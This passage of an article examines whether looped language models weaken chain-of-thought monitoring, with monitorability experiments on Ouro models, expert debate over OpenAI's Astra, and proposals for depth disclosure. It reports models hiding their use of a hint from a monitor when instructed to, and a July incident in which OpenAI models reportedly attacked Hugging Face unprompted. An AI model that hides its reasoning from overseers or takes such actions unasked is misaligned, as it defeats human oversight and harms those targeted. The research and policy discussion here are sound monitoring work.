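AISI's December findings support OpenAI's view that there are other causes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable have weakened since May, some faster than AISI anticipated. Because AISI has also tested Anthropic's models, a design choice in one OpenAI model is unlikely to explain the whole trend, though looping could still be one of several causes.

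### Tests on open looped models

Outsiders can't run Astra with fewer loops to see what changes, but they can vary the loop count in Ouro. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) gave the Ouro-Thinking models questions with a hint, such as the correct answer presented as the user's guess. A monitor then judged from the written reasoning whether the model had relied on the hint.

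The model would have answered some questions correctly without help, so the monitor shouldn't have to flag every correct answer. The researchers estimated the share of correct answers that the hint was responsible for as

*R* = (*P*(correct with hint) − *P*(correct without hint)) / *P*(correct with hint)

and the monitorability score is the share of correct answers that the monitor flags, divided by *R* and capped at 1. If the model is right 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, *R* is 0.75. A monitor that flags 60% of the correct answers then scores 0.8.

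The table shows the three tasks on which the smaller Ouro-Thinking model became clearly less monitorable when instructed in the prompt not to reveal the hint. Each cell gives the result with four loops, then with eight.

| Task | Monitorability | Correct answers | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% / 41.8% | 54.0% / 49.0% | 10,276 / 10,592 |
| Science | 40.8% / 23.6% | 52.4% / 59.3% | 7,082 / 7,432 |
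| Engineering | 54.4% / 43.6% | 64.2% / 56.7% | 7,693 / 8,033 |

Shorter chains seem to explain most of Astra's decline, but they don't explain this one, because the chains didn't get shorter. Changes in accuracy don't explain it either, since across all tasks and both model sizes they had no significant correlation with changes in monitorability. With more loops, the models more often treated the user's guess as a check on their own work, or didn't mention it at all.

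On the other five tasks, monitorability from written reasoning stayed fairly stable. Ouro was also trained mostly with four loops, so the eight used in the experiment are well outside its normal use. Comparing two loops with four would have been better, but with two loops the models repeated themselves too much on some hard tasks. The large drop on the logic task is less certain because that task has only 50 questions.

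The researchers also compared the two-loop Nanbeige4.2-3B with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Under normal conditions, Nanbeige averaged 81.35%, and the others ranged from 67.18% to 76.92%. The models differ in training data and in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that looping helps, but it gives no sign that two loops make a model less monitorable. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang also cite a September experiment in which Kuhn and colleagues found deep recurrent models less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in one setting.

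### The fear of a precedent

Several experts Kahn interviewed or quoted worried less about Astra than about what other companies would do next. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI goes no further, "others might". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote before Pachocki's reply that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the move "potentially reckless".

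Wildeford's argument rests on an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) also connects the reported design to that incident and warns that the design could make such monitoring difficult or impossible. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), was alarmed instead that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". That concern would remain even if Astra turned out not to loop.

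The main reply to the critics is that 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once. In both cases the model applies 64 layers before it writes a token, so the opaque serial depth is the same. The looped version might be easier to study, since researchers can read Ouro's states with the logit lens at the end of each loop.

This reply works for two loops but not for the twenty that worry the critics. Going from 64 distinct layers to 640 of the same width would require roughly ten times as many parameters, while a looped model could reach the same depth with no new ones. Looping therefore removes one of the constraints that have kept depth growing slowly. Each added loop still requires more computation and brings a smaller gain, so recent large looped models run their stacks only two to four times. A rapid increase in loops is unlikely with present training methods, though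 better methods could change this.

Switching to continuous thoughts, or feeding hidden states forward alongside words, would add far more opaque depth than a few loops. The argument from precedent is strongest for these changes, if companies that have accepted a little hidden recurrence find it easier to accept a lot.

Supporters of wider use of latent reasoning can cite better results from a model of a given size and, with some methods, faster answers. Kahn mentions that it might also make a model harder for competitors to distil, because part of its reasoning would be hidden. This is a weak reason for OpenAI to use recurrent depth, since it already hides the raw chains of thought of its reasoning models from users. Pachocki says OpenAI hid them mainly to avoid any pressure to train the chains to look good, and that preventing distillation was a secondary reason.

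A stronger argument is that written reasoning is becoming less informative anyway, so a developer who refuses to loop a model's layers may give up performance and gain only a little time. But even a little time is valuable while other ways to monitor models are unfinished. Pachocki hopes to train monitors with direct access to a network's internals, but still expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck for AI progress. And if several other trends are already making written reasoning less informative, developers have more reason to avoid adding another.

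### Proposals for disclosure and limits

TNW (2026) points out that people on both sides of the dispute helped write a 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The paper recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Pachocki also wants to prevent what he calls "a race into unmonitorability", though he blames confused reporting for the risk of such a race.

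Kokotajlo wants Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, and stresses that it would need careful technical specifications as well as political will. One option is for developers to publish a model's opaque serial depth, or promise to keep it below a ceiling. Publishing this figure would reveal little else about the model's design. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is an informal disclosure of depth, but outsiders would need to know GPT-4's depth to use it.

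A ceiling on depth wouldn't prevent better pretraining from improving a model's ability to reason without words. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) proposes that all frontier labs publish how their base models' perplexity relates to their no-chain-of-thought time horizons, as OpenAI has done. draganover argues that improvements in perplexity consistently increase this ability and that architectural changes such as looping can add to the effect. Data from enough models could show whether looping contributes something beyond better prediction. If it does, looped models would have longer horizons than ordinary models with the same perplexity.

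Anthropic has also released perplexity scores for its pretrained models, and draganover says both companies are discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. Winter (2026) takes a firmer position in *Suspicious Minds*, arguing that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

In the system card, OpenAI commits not to accept further losses in monitoring beyond a certain point unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to situations outside its training. It gives no figure for that point. Pachocki goes further in *An Alien Mind* and calls for widely mandated safety bars that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. An auditor could enforce such a bar only if developers agreed on what to measure. Unwritten ability, the readability of the chain and the depth of the network can each get worse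 while the others stay the same.
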